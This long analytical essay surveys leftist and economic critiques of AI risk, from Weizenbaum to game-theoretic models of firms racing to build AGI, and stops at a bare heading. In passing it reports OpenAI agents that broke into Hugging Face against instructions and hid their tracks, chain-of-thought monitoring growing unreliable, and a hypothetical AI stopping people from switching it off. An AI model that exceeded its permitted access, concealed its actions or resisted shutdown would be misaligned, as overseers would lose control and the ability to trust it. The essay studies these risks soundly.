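In the 1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's own words into questions. If someone mentioned her mother, it might ask her to say more about her family. The program understood nothing. His secretary knew this, because she had watched him work on it for months, but she still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists proposed developing such programs to treat patients.

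Weizenbaum held that computers ought not to do certain tasks, whether or not they can. He thought that even a program much better than ELIZA shouldn't treat patients. He distinguished deciding, which a computer can do by following rules, from choosing, which takes judgement that people acquire by living a human life. When his fellow computer scientist John McCarthy asked what judges know that nobody could tell a computer, Weizenbaum found the question obscene.

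This conclusion doesn't go out of date as computers improve, which is unusual for a 1976 book about AI. But applying it requires a way to tell which tasks are off limits, and McCarthy complained in a review that moralising that is both vehement and vague invites authoritarian abuse. Weizenbaum would have to explain why someone who lives a hundred miles from the nearest therapist would be wrong to prefer a program to nobody.

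Weizenbaum was more persuasive when he followed Horkheimer and asked what a project was for. Researchers were then trying to make computers recognise speech. He suspected that governments would use the technology to listen in on telephone calls, and he objected that his colleagues treated this as somebody else's problem.

The American military paid for much of that research, so Weizenbaum's complaint was not mainly about capitalism. He also rejected the compulsion claim as an excuse. He called the belief that technology develops inevitably "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience", because it hides the people who could refuse to do the work. A researcher is still choosing to build a system even if she is right that a rival would build it anyway.

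### Capital that needs few workers

Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff put competition at the centre of their Marxist study *Inhuman Power* (2019). They treated AI as the latest stage of the process in which firms replace workers with machines to undercut one another. They expected AI to become part of the infrastructure that every business relies on, as electricity did. They also considered what would happen if machines could eventually do any work people do.

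Marx's worked example shows why firms would go along with this. With the new method, each firm makes 24 articles a day at a cost of eight and a half pence each, and pays five shillings a day in wages. If one owner replaced his workers with machines that cost a shilling a day, his articles would cost six and a half pence each. If he then sold them for eightpence, every firm that still employed people would lose money, even if its owner cared about the staff.

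Each owner gains by dismissing his staff, even though workers without wages can't buy anything and even if all owners lose customers when everyone does it. Most of an owner's customers work for someone else, so he saves his staff's whole wage bill and loses only the little they spent on his goods. Firms can also sell to other firms. A mine can supply a chip factory, which supplies a data centre, which runs the mine, and the owners can live on the profits.

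Marx thought that only human labour creates new value, so an economy without workers should have no surplus value. Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors asked whether his reasons for excluding machines would still apply to a machine as adaptable as a person. Whatever the answer, an owner whose goods cost less to make can still undercut his rivals.

More importantly, machines that could do everything would end capital's dependence on workers while leaving workers as dependent on capital as before. In Mau's account, workers depend on capital for a living, but capital also depends on them, which is why strikes work.

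The evidence that this is happening is weak so far. In *Artificial intelligence, human flourishing*, Demarty (2025) saw fewer junior jobs in software engineering, where he works, but attributed much of the decline to the end of near-zero interest rates, after which technology companies cut jobs that never came back. *Inhuman Power* describes where competition would lead if the technology became good enough, but economics alone can't establish that it will.

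### The race to make people obsolete

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, took up the same possibility in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), a cover story for the American socialist magazine Jacobin. In his summary of the article, *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, he imagines a model that does most of a worker's tasks for a few dollars a day. Every copy would be very profitable, so companies would run as many as they could. If some copies did AI research, they would help build better models, which would be even more profitable.

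Lovely argues that by the time a system was powerful enough to threaten humanity, it would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and unplugging it would be harder than unplugging the New York Stock Exchange. The system wouldn't have to hate people to harm them. Lovely borrows an example from Stephen Hawking, in which engineers who build a hydroelectric dam flood an anthill without any malice toward the ants.

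Lovely cites a 2022 survey to show that people in the field share the worry. Nearly half of the machine-learning researchers who responded gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Only about one in six of those invited took part, and researchers who worry about extinction may have been more likely to respond. The survey also measures only what researchers believe, and they have no past cases to learn from.

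His book *Obsolete* (2026) is about the "Obsoleting Machine", his term for a machine that produces labour itself. According to Jacobin's review, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), he bases this idea on the companies' own statements. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The reviewer concludes that OpenAI is trying to turn capital into labour and so end capital's dependence on workers.

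Machines that outperform people don't necessarily replace them, though. A firm with one machine might earn $100 an hour by having it draft contracts, or $20 an hour by having it answer the phone. A human receptionist earns the firm $15 an hour, before her wages. The machine is better at her job, but the firm would lose $80 an hour by moving it from contracts to the phone, so she stays employed. If the firm can rent a second machine for $1 an hour, that machine earns $19 an hour after rent by answering the phone, and the receptionist couldn't compete even if she worked for nothing. Lovely's conclusion therefore requires machines to be cheap and plentiful as well as good.

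According to the review, Lovely divides the AI debate into "worriers", who think AGI is possible and probably catastrophic, "accelerationists", who want it as soon as possible, and "critics", who doubt it is possible and tend to dismiss talk of it as hype. He calls himself a "reformer" instead. He blames both AI's present harms and its possible catastrophes on "competitive pressure, concentrated power, and a staggering lack of accountability". His examples of present harm include chatbots that have encouraged teenagers to kill themselves.

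The harms could plausibly share a cause, since a company that releases a chatbot before testing how it talks to suicidal teenagers may also skip other tests. But they may need different remedies, because a court can make a company pay after a chatbot has hurt someone, and that would be impossible after human extinction.

In *My Book Obsolete is Available Now!*, Lovely wrote that the current path leads to dystopia if the machines obey their makers, because a few companies would own all the labour, and to doom if they don't, because nobody would control them. His case against the companies is stronger than one based only on loss of control, because solving the technical problem of AI alignment would still leave the problem of ownership. His conclusion that the whole project should stop doesn't depend on Marx. Lovely reports in *Obsolete is a Financial Times Best Economics Book of 2026!* that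 the newspaper's reviewer was astonished at how complacent people are about the risks.

The events of 2026 only partly support his claim that a valuable system would be hard to switch off. OpenAI shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which must have cost it sales. But customers did not yet rely on that model, and withdrawing one they already rely on would be a better test.

### Couldry's deeper misalignment

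Nick Couldry, a sociologist of media, starts from a dilemma at OpenAI in *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026), which Jacobin published in November. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. He had also warned that OpenAI was losing one of its main ways of checking its models. Its researchers read a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and this was becoming a less reliable guide to what the model was doing. (Weizenbaum had devoted a chapter to programs that nobody understands any longer, though he was thinking of ones that many programmers had patched over the years.)

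Couldry thinks that in any reasonable world this would be enough to stop development. Pachocki proposed only to pace it, arguing that self-improvement "is the only way to remain at the AI frontier". Couldry sees this reasoning as a symptom of a deeper problem, capitalism. He argues that very powerful computation will inevitably conflict with human life when companies develop it "almost exclusively to serve economic ends", which he lists as corporate profit, national economic competition and abstract efficiency.

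Pachocki's remark is good evidence that competition affects decisions at OpenAI, because he was giving his reasons in public and had nothing to gain by sounding reckless. It is weaker evidence that competition leaves OpenAI no choice, because even if self-improvement is the only way to stay at the frontier, OpenAI could fall a year behind and still sell useful models. Its survival would depend on how many investors and customers left, which Couldry doesn't estimate.

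The word "inevitably" is also too strong. Couldry acknowledges that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and he reasonably doubts that a company would do the same just before a huge stock-market flotation. But if he is right that such circumstances matter, the outcome isn't inevitable. Only the first of his three ends is distinctively capitalist. Countries without capitalists have also competed economically, and Horkheimer traced the worship of efficiency to long before capitalism.

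Couldry's essay uses "misalignment" for two problems. In *Separating AI's Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) recommend distinguishing a technology's own faults from those of the political and economic system around it. Couldry makes a strong case about OpenAI's decision to carry on regardless, but abolishing profit wouldn't make the models easier to interpret.

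Couldry also accuses AI companies of preying on human life by training their models on almost everything people have written or made. In *AI's Colonial Reckoning*, Couldry and Mejias (2026) connect this extraction of data with colonialism as well as capitalism. Critics who disagree about the risk of extinction can agree on this complaint because it doesn't depend on AI becoming dangerous.

### Is the danger real?

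Sebastian Wittekindt, writing for the Revolutionary Communist International, a Trotskyist organisation, is one of the critics who agree with Couldry about the data but disagree about the danger. Wittekindt's *Is AI going to kill us all?* (2026) responds to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon most feared that an AI system would do AI research, make itself more intelligent and set off an "intelligence explosion". Wittekindt says this "remains an impossibility" with today's technology.

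His reason is that AI has improved mainly because companies trained larger models on more data, which came from people. He thinks the models get their abilities from humanity's collective knowledge, and that bottlenecks limit how fast they can advance.

But a system that learns from people can still go beyond them, and some systems don't need human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any person by playing only against itself. Companies now train language models by having them attempt problems in mathematics and programming and rewarding the answers that a computer verifies as correct. Wittekindt's argument is stronger where checking an answer takes a lot of time and computing power. The rules of chess determine who has won, but researchers may need thousands of chips for weeks to find out whether a new way of training a large model works.

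Whether self-improvement leads to explosive growth depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. If a system makes itself 10 per cent better in every round, it is more than a hundred times better after fifty rounds. If the first round adds 10 per cent but each later round adds half as much as the one before, the system never gets more than about 21 per cent better than it was at the start.

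The philosopher David Thorstad makes this point more carefully than Wittekindt does, arguing in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that predictions of an explosion rest on assumptions about growth that their defenders haven't adequately supported. His argument gives reason to doubt an explosion but doesn't show that one is impossible. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to such criticism, accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but maintains that self-improvement could still change what models can do enough, and quickly enough, to matter for safety. This middle position seems the most defensible in late 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist treats self-improvement as something to pace.

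Wittekindt is right that nobody should fear extinction from current models. Coxon agrees, and told interviewers that the worst these models could do was perhaps to hack into something and damage infrastructure. However, losing control of AI doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Phillips (2026) writes in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had explicit instructions not to go online, and that they tried to cover their tracks.

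In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the British socialist writer Richard Seymour argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. Researchers may say that it "wants" something when this helps them predict its output, but the word only describes a pattern in that output. According to Seymour, people who predict catastrophe treat the described goal as a real cause that can produce further goals, such as staying switched on.

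This is a fair objection to some arguments about AI. If a model's "goal" is only a pattern that researchers saw in their tests, they can't assume the pattern will continue in situations they haven't tested. But the same uncertainty makes it hard to be sure the model is safe. A system can also cause harm without having goals, and Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in whether or not the agents had goals in Seymour's sense.

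A related argument draws on reification, the Marxist term for mistaking a relation between people for a thing. Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* endorses Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi's view that language models resemble libraries, markets and bureaucracies more than minds, because they connect their users with the people who wrote the training text. This view is a useful corrective for anyone who thinks of a chatbot as a god, but it fits a question-answering model better than it fits an AI swarm that breaks into another company's computers.

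### Whom does the fear serve?

Seymour also thinks that the fear helps the industry. He uses Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. In his view, saying that AI could end the world makes it sound worth investing in. The danger also gives conscientious people a reason to build it, because otherwise someone worse will. Seymour accepts that Coxon believes what he says.

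Other critics suggest further ways that companies could benefit. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* points out that while people are discussing what AI might one day decide to do, they are not discussing what its makers are choosing to do now. It adds that a slowdown might give some companies time to raise their profits before selling shares to the public.

Demarty, who finds talk of superintelligence "a little silly", offers the most detailed economic explanation of the hype. After the financial crash of 2008, low interest rates led pension funds and other large investors to seek better returns, and some of their money went to start-ups that grew for years without making a profit. When rates rose in 2022, this money dried up. ChatGPT appeared the same year, and Demarty argues that technology investors needed a reason to turn on the "infinite money-spigot" again. This explains why investors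 were eager to believe in AI, but they would have been just as eager if the technology were useless.

Leigh Phillips, a socialist journalist, answered the critics of criti-hype in Jacobin the day after Seymour's article appeared there. He points out that in the story of the boy who cried wolf, a wolf does eventually come. He also cites people who warn about AI without selling it, including Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who is worried about the banking system. Bailey's warning counts against the idea that fear of AI is only a marketing technique, though a warning about banks isn't evidence that AI will cause extinction.

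The political response is also a problem for Seymour's argument. Phillips reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, which a sales pitch would be unlikely to prompt. According to Links' *The silent bomb*, President Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and wrote "Don't kill the Golden Goose". That message is as useful to an AI company that wants to avoid regulation as talk of doom is to one seeking investment.

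Critical theorists can explain executives' warnings of disaster as advertising and their silence as protecting profits. Since their theory fits both, neither is evidence for it. Researchers need to study AI systems to find out whether AI is dangerous. To find out whether competition drives the companies, they need to study what the companies do when caution would cost them money.

### Much about competition, little about character

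Most of these critics rely on the compulsion claim. *Inhuman Power* follows Marx in treating capitalists as people who do what competition requires. *Why We Fear AI* makes the claim outright about oil companies, where "no CEO, no board member is properly free to will otherwise". The Links essay says that AI companies have now admitted they can't stop on their own, because whoever slows down will lose to competitors. This overstates Amodei's concession that a company slowing down alone would lose some of its advantage.

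Critics offer much less evidence that AI companies select acquisitive people or make the people in them acquisitive. The Links essay comes closest to the second claim when it says that AI shapes the consciousness of billions, but it is referring to users. Couldry mentions a "technological will to power" without saying who has it or where they got it.

Weizenbaum described the "compulsive programmer", who sat at a terminal for twenty or thirty hours at a stretch and barely ate or washed. This programmer wanted mastery over a small world, and he could have wanted it in any economy. Weizenbaum compared him to a gambler and blamed the attraction of the computer more than the market.

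Lovely's portraits of powerful people in AI suggest selection more than formation. He reports that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness from AI as "sentimental nonsense", and that the computer scientist Richard Sutton has said people should not resist being succeeded by machines. Neither view expresses a desire for wealth, and neither man had to hold his view to succeed, since Page, for example, made his fortune from a search engine.

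Sam Altman is a more relevant example. Lovely quotes him as saying that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He said this some months before he co-founded OpenAI, so he can't have got this attitude from running it. He may have picked it up earlier in Silicon Valley, investors may have backed him because he had it, or he may have been joking.

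## Is capitalism comparable to a misaligned AI?

Couldry calls capitalism the real misalignment problem, and other writers have compared capitalism with a misaligned AI in more detail. The comparison usually starts from a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. In it, someone designs a powerful AI to make paperclips, and the AI turns first the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. It does this because its goal leaves out almost everything else its designers cared about, not because it is malicious.

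In this comparison, firms pursue profit as the AI pursues paperclips. Profit is measurable, and it partly tracks what people value, since a company usually has to sell them something they want. But on this argument, profit becomes a less accurate proxy for what people value as companies get better at making it. The general principle is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, Thomas (2019) argues that AI makes this problem worse because it is so efficient at optimising metrics.

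Suppose a social media company earns a penny for every minute that a user spends on its app. Each of the user's first 30 minutes a day is worth one point to her, because she hears from her friends. Each later minute costs her half a point, because she would have been better off asleep. At first the company can only raise her use from 10 minutes to 30, so its profits and her welfare rise together. Then it builds better software and gets her to 60 minutes. The company now earns twice as much, but her benefit has fallen from 30 points to 15. At 90 minutes she gains nothing overall, and at 120 she is 15 points worse off than without the app. Her welfare fell because the company got better at pursuing the same goal.

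### Does the likeness make fear of AI silly?

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, used the comparison to argue against people who worry about AI. Elon Musk had described an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the planet with strawberry fields. Chiang thought this AI was growing exponentially and destroying its competitors, as every technology start-up wishes it could. He concluded that Silicon Valley had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He thought the fears were probably genuine but did not think they reflected a real threat.

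Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that corporations and future AIs could both optimise for one thing and ignore everything else people value. But he argued that this similarity doesn't make superintelligent AI impossible, just as the similarity between fusion power plants and stars doesn't make fusion power impossible. The idea of misaligned AI came from Bostrom, at Oxford, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky before technology billionaires took it up.

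Several of Alexander's readers said he had missed the point, because Chiang was writing about the dangers of capitalism. That fairly describes most of the essay, but Alexander is right about the inference. If anything, the likeness supports the opposite conclusion. If companies run by people already do harm by pursuing a proxy, that is some reason to expect a more capable machine with a badly chosen goal to do harm too.

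### One goal or several

In his 2017 talk *Dude you broke the Future*, Charles Stross called corporations "very old, very slow AIs". He said that a brewer, a car maker and an insurer have different overt goals but share the implicit goal of generating revenue, because a company without revenue goes bust or is taken over by a bigger one. This is close to Marx's view of capital as money that must return as more money.

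But Stross also said that real corporations have "multiple agendas", including expanding into new markets and satisfying whoever is in charge. These can conflict, as when Uber spent heavily on subsidising its drivers to put competitors out of business, which helps market share but hurts that year's profit. A founder who controls the social media company's board can also stop at 30 minutes and accept a smaller income, whereas the paperclip AI would never accept fewer paperclips.

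Another difference, identified by a commenter on MetaFilter's *Dude you broke the future*, is that a corporation's goal depends on other people, unlike the paperclip AI's. The corporation needs people to buy what it makes, which gives it a reason to adapt to them.

### Who is in charge?

Nobody acts for a whole economy the way a board can act for a company. Alexander made this central to his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), named after the god who demands sacrifices in Allen Ginsberg's poem. In the passage LessWrong quotes, people competing for something get a chance to "throw some other value under the bus" to gain more of it. Those who take the chance prosper and the others die out. Eventually everyone is worse off, in about the same relative position as before, and the process repeats until they have nothing left to sacrifice.

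Alexander's example of fish farms, which the blog Nintil retells, shows how the trap works. A thousand farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if nobody filters it, they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, so if everyone has one, they all earn $700. But a farmer who disconnects his filter saves $300 and loses only $1 from his own pollution, so he is $299 better off whatever the others do. Once 700 farmers have disconnected their filters, the 300 who still pay for them earn nothing, and if any more disconnect, those still paying lose money.

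This example combines the compulsion and selection claims, because competition pushes each farmer to pollute and ruins those who won't. However, it fits the paperclip story badly, because an engineer could fix the paperclip AI by changing its goal, while replacing one greedy farmer with a kind one would raise each farm's income by only $1. The farmers need an enforceable rule. Alexander knew that his god was a metaphor. According to *Meditations on meditations on Moloch*, he thought that picturing the whole system as a single being helps people notice how little it resembles one.

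Nintil's main objection is that competition is rarely this intense. Alexander also imagined a sweatshop owner who would like to pay his workers more but can't, because his rivals would undercut him. Nintil answers that this is true by definition under perfect competition, but that perfect competition doesn't exist. Real competitors talk, make agreements and deal with each other repeatedly. In 2000, for example, PayPal was competing so hard with Musk's X.com that many PayPal staff worked 100-hour weeks, until the companies merged. And many sweatshop owners may not care about their workers, in which case low wages reflect what the owners want rather than a failure to coordinate.

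These are good reasons to doubt that competition destroys every value it can. But if even one fish farmer reliably cheats, the agreement can start to break down, as the Blackburn mill owners discovered. A merger also has a drawback, since a company without rivals may treat its customers worse.

### Foresight and second thoughts

Planning makes the paperclip AI much more dangerous, because it could foresee that people will try to switch it off and stop them. Companies can plan too. Stross describes how car makers lobbied for laws that favoured cars over buses and trams. But an economy contains thousands of separate plans, many of which conflict. A bus company, for example, will lobby for the opposite laws.

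Nintil argues that markets have an advantage over evolution because people can look ahead. If they expect a metal, or any other good with a price, to become scarce, they can start using less of it now. But this foresight won't lead a mine owner to protect a river unless he expects to pay for polluting it.

Chiang was more interested in whether a system can question its goals, which he called "insight". An adult can ask whether she is doing the right thing, but the strawberry AI can't. Chiang thought corporations can't either. The people who run them can, but he said capitalism doesn't reward them for it and erodes the ability by teaching them to replace their own idea of what is good with whatever the market decides. This combines Horkheimer's complaint about instrumental reason with a claim that capitalism changes how people judge what is good. Chiang offered no evidence for the second claim.

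The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes one way it could happen, which he calls "value capture": someone's surroundings present her with a simplified version of her values, and the simple version takes over. For example, she starts exercising for her health, buys a Fitbit, and ends up caring about what it measures. An engineer at the social media company could change in the same way. She joins because she wants to help people keep in touch, sees a chart of minutes per user every morning, and after a few years is pleased whenever the line goes up.

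### People can say no

The comparison is weakest on correction, because a company has to deal with customers, employees and voters, and the paperclip AI has none of these. Companies can also learn a great deal from prices about what people want. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem*, an essay on Greco and Wansley's blog, illustrates this with windscreen wipers. Soviet drivers often had none, because thieves took them and replacements were hard to find. Soviet planners may have wanted to serve people's needs, but they couldn't work out how many wipers would break or be stolen each year. In a market economy, people who need wipers buy them, the price rises if there are too few, and factories make more.

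The essay nevertheless argues that the AI alignment problem is a special case of a larger one in capitalism, because what people will pay for isn't always good for them. Purdue Pharma marketed the opioid OxyContin by playing down how addictive it was. Doctors prescribed it, pharmacies kept filling the prescriptions, and consultants at McKinsey suggested paying distributors a rebate whenever one of their customers overdosed. Over two decades, hundreds of thousands of Americans died of opioid overdoses. Each of these businesses made money from the same product, so they didn't need to conspire.

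One reader replied that capitalism had worked as designed in this case, by giving people what they wanted, and that the real mismatch was between people's desires and their own good. This is partly right, but it understates Purdue's responsibility. Patients who believed the drug carried little risk of addiction didn't know what they were buying, so their willingness to pay was poor evidence even of what they wanted.

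The user of the social media app can correct the company to some extent by leaving. If leaving is easy, she will probably do it before her use reaches 90 minutes, the point at which the app is no longer worth having. This keeps her from being worse off overall, but the company can still take nearly all of her benefit. A rival app that stopped at 30 minutes would serve her better if her friends were on it.

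Voters can also correct companies through regulation. Seat belts weren't standard in cars in the 1950s, but governments later required them. Stross points out, however, that regulators often come from the industry they regulate and can be very slow. The European Union's rule about cookie notices arrived in 2011, when websites already had other ways to track people. Chiang complained in 2017 that Facebook didn't sell a version without advertisements. The company began selling one in Europe in 2023, after courts and regulators there restricted its use of personal data.

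So capitalism is like a misaligned AI that people can partly steer, which makes it much less frightening than Bostrom's as long as they keep that ability. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem* ends with the question of whether they will. Until recently, companies had to rely on human employees, whose consciences sometimes limited what the companies did, and AI may replace some of those employees.

### Gradual disempowerment

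*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this worry from employees' consciences to society as a whole. It gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well: people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and these systems have always needed people's labour and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society that didn't need them.

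In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies sell people things like coffee because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI does the work instead, the money will go elsewhere unless someone redistributes it. Companies that insist on human oversight will lose business to faster ones that don't. People will also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which will make replacing them more attractive.

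The argument about states is similar. A government that cares nothing for its citizens may still spend £10,000 on a child's education if she will later pay an extra £15,000 in tax. If AI does her job, the spending brings in no extra tax, and only a government that cares about her, or needs her vote, will pay for it. Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", which depend less on their citizens because they live on income such as oil revenue. Even a dictator has needed soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd, but he could use machines instead.

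Culture also depends on people. An ideology that ruined the communities holding it used to disappear with them. If AI systems can spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology could survive without human believers.

People could lose control of the system as a whole even if no AI plotted against them and each one did exactly what its owner asked. They might stay rich while their influence shrank, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

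People could try to prevent this by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money. But citizens would then depend on the state for income, and the state would no longer need their taxes. A country that restricted AI might also fall behind others that didn't, which is a problem of rivalry between states as much as of capitalism.

This argument is stronger than the comparison with a paperclip AI because it doesn't depend on capitalism having a single goal or planning anything. Even if customers, workers and voters have kept companies in check, the argument explains why they might lose that power, so pointing out how well markets have served people so far doesn't refute it.

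However, its premises are open to dispute. The argument depends on AI replacing most human labour, but an AI that is better than people at everything might still leave them jobs if it were scarce, as the receptionist example showed. It also depends on competition eventually displacing anyone who keeps people in charge, and any slack that companies and states have would slow this. If AI systems do what people ask, people could also ask them for help in keeping control. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests, though they doubt that making each system obedient would be enough.

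Another disputed premise is that states treat people well mainly because they need them. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies spend a great deal on their pensions and health care. Norway has had large oil revenues since the 1970s and is still a generous democracy. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners vote, and that Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its army and hospitals. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, which suggests that good institutions can outlast some of the state's dependence on its people that helped create them.

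People might also keep their influence by owning shares in the companies that use AI. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that ownership isn't enough when technology changes quickly, since England's landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the advantages. This is a reasonable warning about influence, but many of those aristocrats stayed rich for generations, so their history supports the relative version of the argument much better than the absolute one. Their lasting wealth is also little reassurance for people who own no shares.

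## When does a race reduce spending on safety?

A fish farmer who disconnects his filter suffers only a thousandth of the harm caused by his waste. An AI catastrophe, however, might ruin the company that caused it along with everyone else, so the company's owners have a selfish reason to pay for safety. This makes a race harder to explain than pollution. Researchers have built formal models to study when that selfish reason is strong enough to prevent a race.

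### The original model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams racing to build the first AI. They assumed that this AI would transform the world, and that a team could improve its chance of finishing first by taking fewer precautions. In the model, the other teams stop once one succeeds, so only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster. They then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

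"Racing to the Precipice" finds that extra teams can make a disaster more likely, and so can enmity, which is how much a team would mind a rival's success. This is especially true when taking risks matters more than skill. A team can run its own tests without losing the race if it is so good that nobody could catch it even by skipping every test, but no team has that security when skipping tests could put the weakest team in front.

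*Racing to the Precipice* finds that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another. Two teams that know they are almost level also know that skipping one test could decide the race, while teams that don't know each other's progress can't tell whether skipping it would make any difference. But each team in this model chooses its precautions only once, so the teams can't use what they learn about each other to enforce an agreement.

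### A race between two firms

Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 100, which the winner collects only if there is no catastrophe. If there is one, each firm loses 60, whichever of them caused it. The risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent if the winner went slowly and 20 per cent if it went fast. Firms going at the same speed are equally likely to win, and a fast firm beats a slow one 90 per cent of the time.

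If both firms go slowly, each can expect 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 from the prize, minus 0.05 × 60 for the risk, or 44.5. If only one goes fast, the overall risk rises to 18.5 per cent, because the fast firm will probably win. The fast firm can then expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.185 × 60, or 60.9, and the slow one 0.1 × 0.95 × 100 − 0.185 × 60, or −1.6. If both go fast, each can expect 28.

The table also shows what happens if a catastrophe costs each firm 250 and everything else stays the same.

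| Choices | Expected payoffs if a catastrophe costs 60 | Expected payoffs if it costs 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 44.5 each | 35 each |
| One fast, one slow | 60.9 for the fast firm, −1.6 for the slow one | 25.75 for the fast firm, −36.75 for the slow one |
| Both fast | 28 each | −10 each |

When the loss is 60, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by going fast, whatever the other does, so both go fast and get 28 each. Each would have got 44.5 if both had gone slowly.

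When the loss is 250, a firm does best by copying its rival. If the rival is slow, going slowly pays 35 and going fast pays 25.75. If the rival is fast, going fast loses 10 and going slowly loses 36.75. Both firms going slowly and both going fast are now stable outcomes, because neither firm would want to change its speed alone. The firms have a coordination problem. Both would prefer to go slowly together, but each needs to trust the other to do so. On these figures, a firm should go slowly only if it is at least 74 per cent sure that its rival will.

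The dilemma becomes a coordination problem when the loss reaches about 181. Above about 2,033, racing is no longer stable, because even a firm with a fast rival would rather go slowly and keep a small chance that the safer system wins.

The distinction matters for anyone who wants one company to slow down first. If a firm commits itself to going slowly, its rival will go fast when the loss is 60, leaving the first firm with a payoff of −1.6, but will slow down too when the loss is 250. The same firms may or may not be in a prisoner's dilemma, depending on the numbers, though people often assume they are in one when arguing that developers must build dangerous AI because someone else will. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, sensibly invites readers to try their own estimates of the chance of doom.

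The choice depends on how large a loss the people in charge think they face. An investor who thinks only about his shares can't lose more than he put in, so his loss may be nearer 60. An executive who believes a catastrophe would kill her children should put it much higher. If the industry's leaders believe their own warnings, they are more likely to have a coordination problem than a prisoner's dilemma, and they have less excuse for not trying to solve it.

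### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to AGI, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival. A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size, but above that size firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

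It can be rational for firms to compete for something that is worth less than nothing. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

The two-firm example works the same way when the loss is 250. Each firm expects to lose 10 by racing, but if it stays out and a fast rival wins, it expects to lose 50. Either way it faces a 20 per cent risk of losing 250, but racing adds an expected 40 from the prize.

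This reasoning assumes that the rival will go fast anyway. But a rival left alone would have no reason to hurry, since it could expect 82.5 by going slowly and only 30 by going fast. The firm that dropped out would then expect to lose 12.5, not much more than the 10 it would expect to lose by racing. If the loss from a catastrophe were 300, dropping out would be better. A firm with one rival should therefore check whether its own presence in the race is making the rival hurry. The excuse that others will go fast anyway is more convincing when there are nine other firms, because one firm's departure would change little.

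The University of Chicago's article suggests this result helps explain why some AI leaders warn about the technology while investing billions in it. The result shows they could be both sincere and rational. However, a leader who expects a large profit and privately thinks the risk is small would behave the same way, so we can't use the model to tell which kind of leader we have.

Bueno de Mesquita similarly concludes that even companies with no public spirit may ask for regulation, because common rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. The Staffordshire potters gave much the same reason for their 1863 petition.

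The three researchers also find that one firm can sometimes slow the whole race by committing to more safety, and that everyone may benefit. If firms can adjust their speed by degrees, a firm whose rival slows down needs less speed to keep the same chance of winning, so it may slow down too. This is harder to see in the two-firm example, where firms can only choose fast or slow. The commitment also has to be credible. When the loss is 250, a promise to go slowly is easy to believe once the rival has also slowed, because breaking it would leave the firm 9.25 worse off. When the loss is 60, breaking it would leave the firm 16.4 better off, so the rival would want something firmer than a promise.

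In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner but doesn't always make it more dangerous. If there are only a few firms, they may use some of the extra resources for safety, but once the market exceeds the critical size, extra resources raise the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore make a small industry less safe, even while slowing its progress toward AGI.

### Do more rivals make the race worse?

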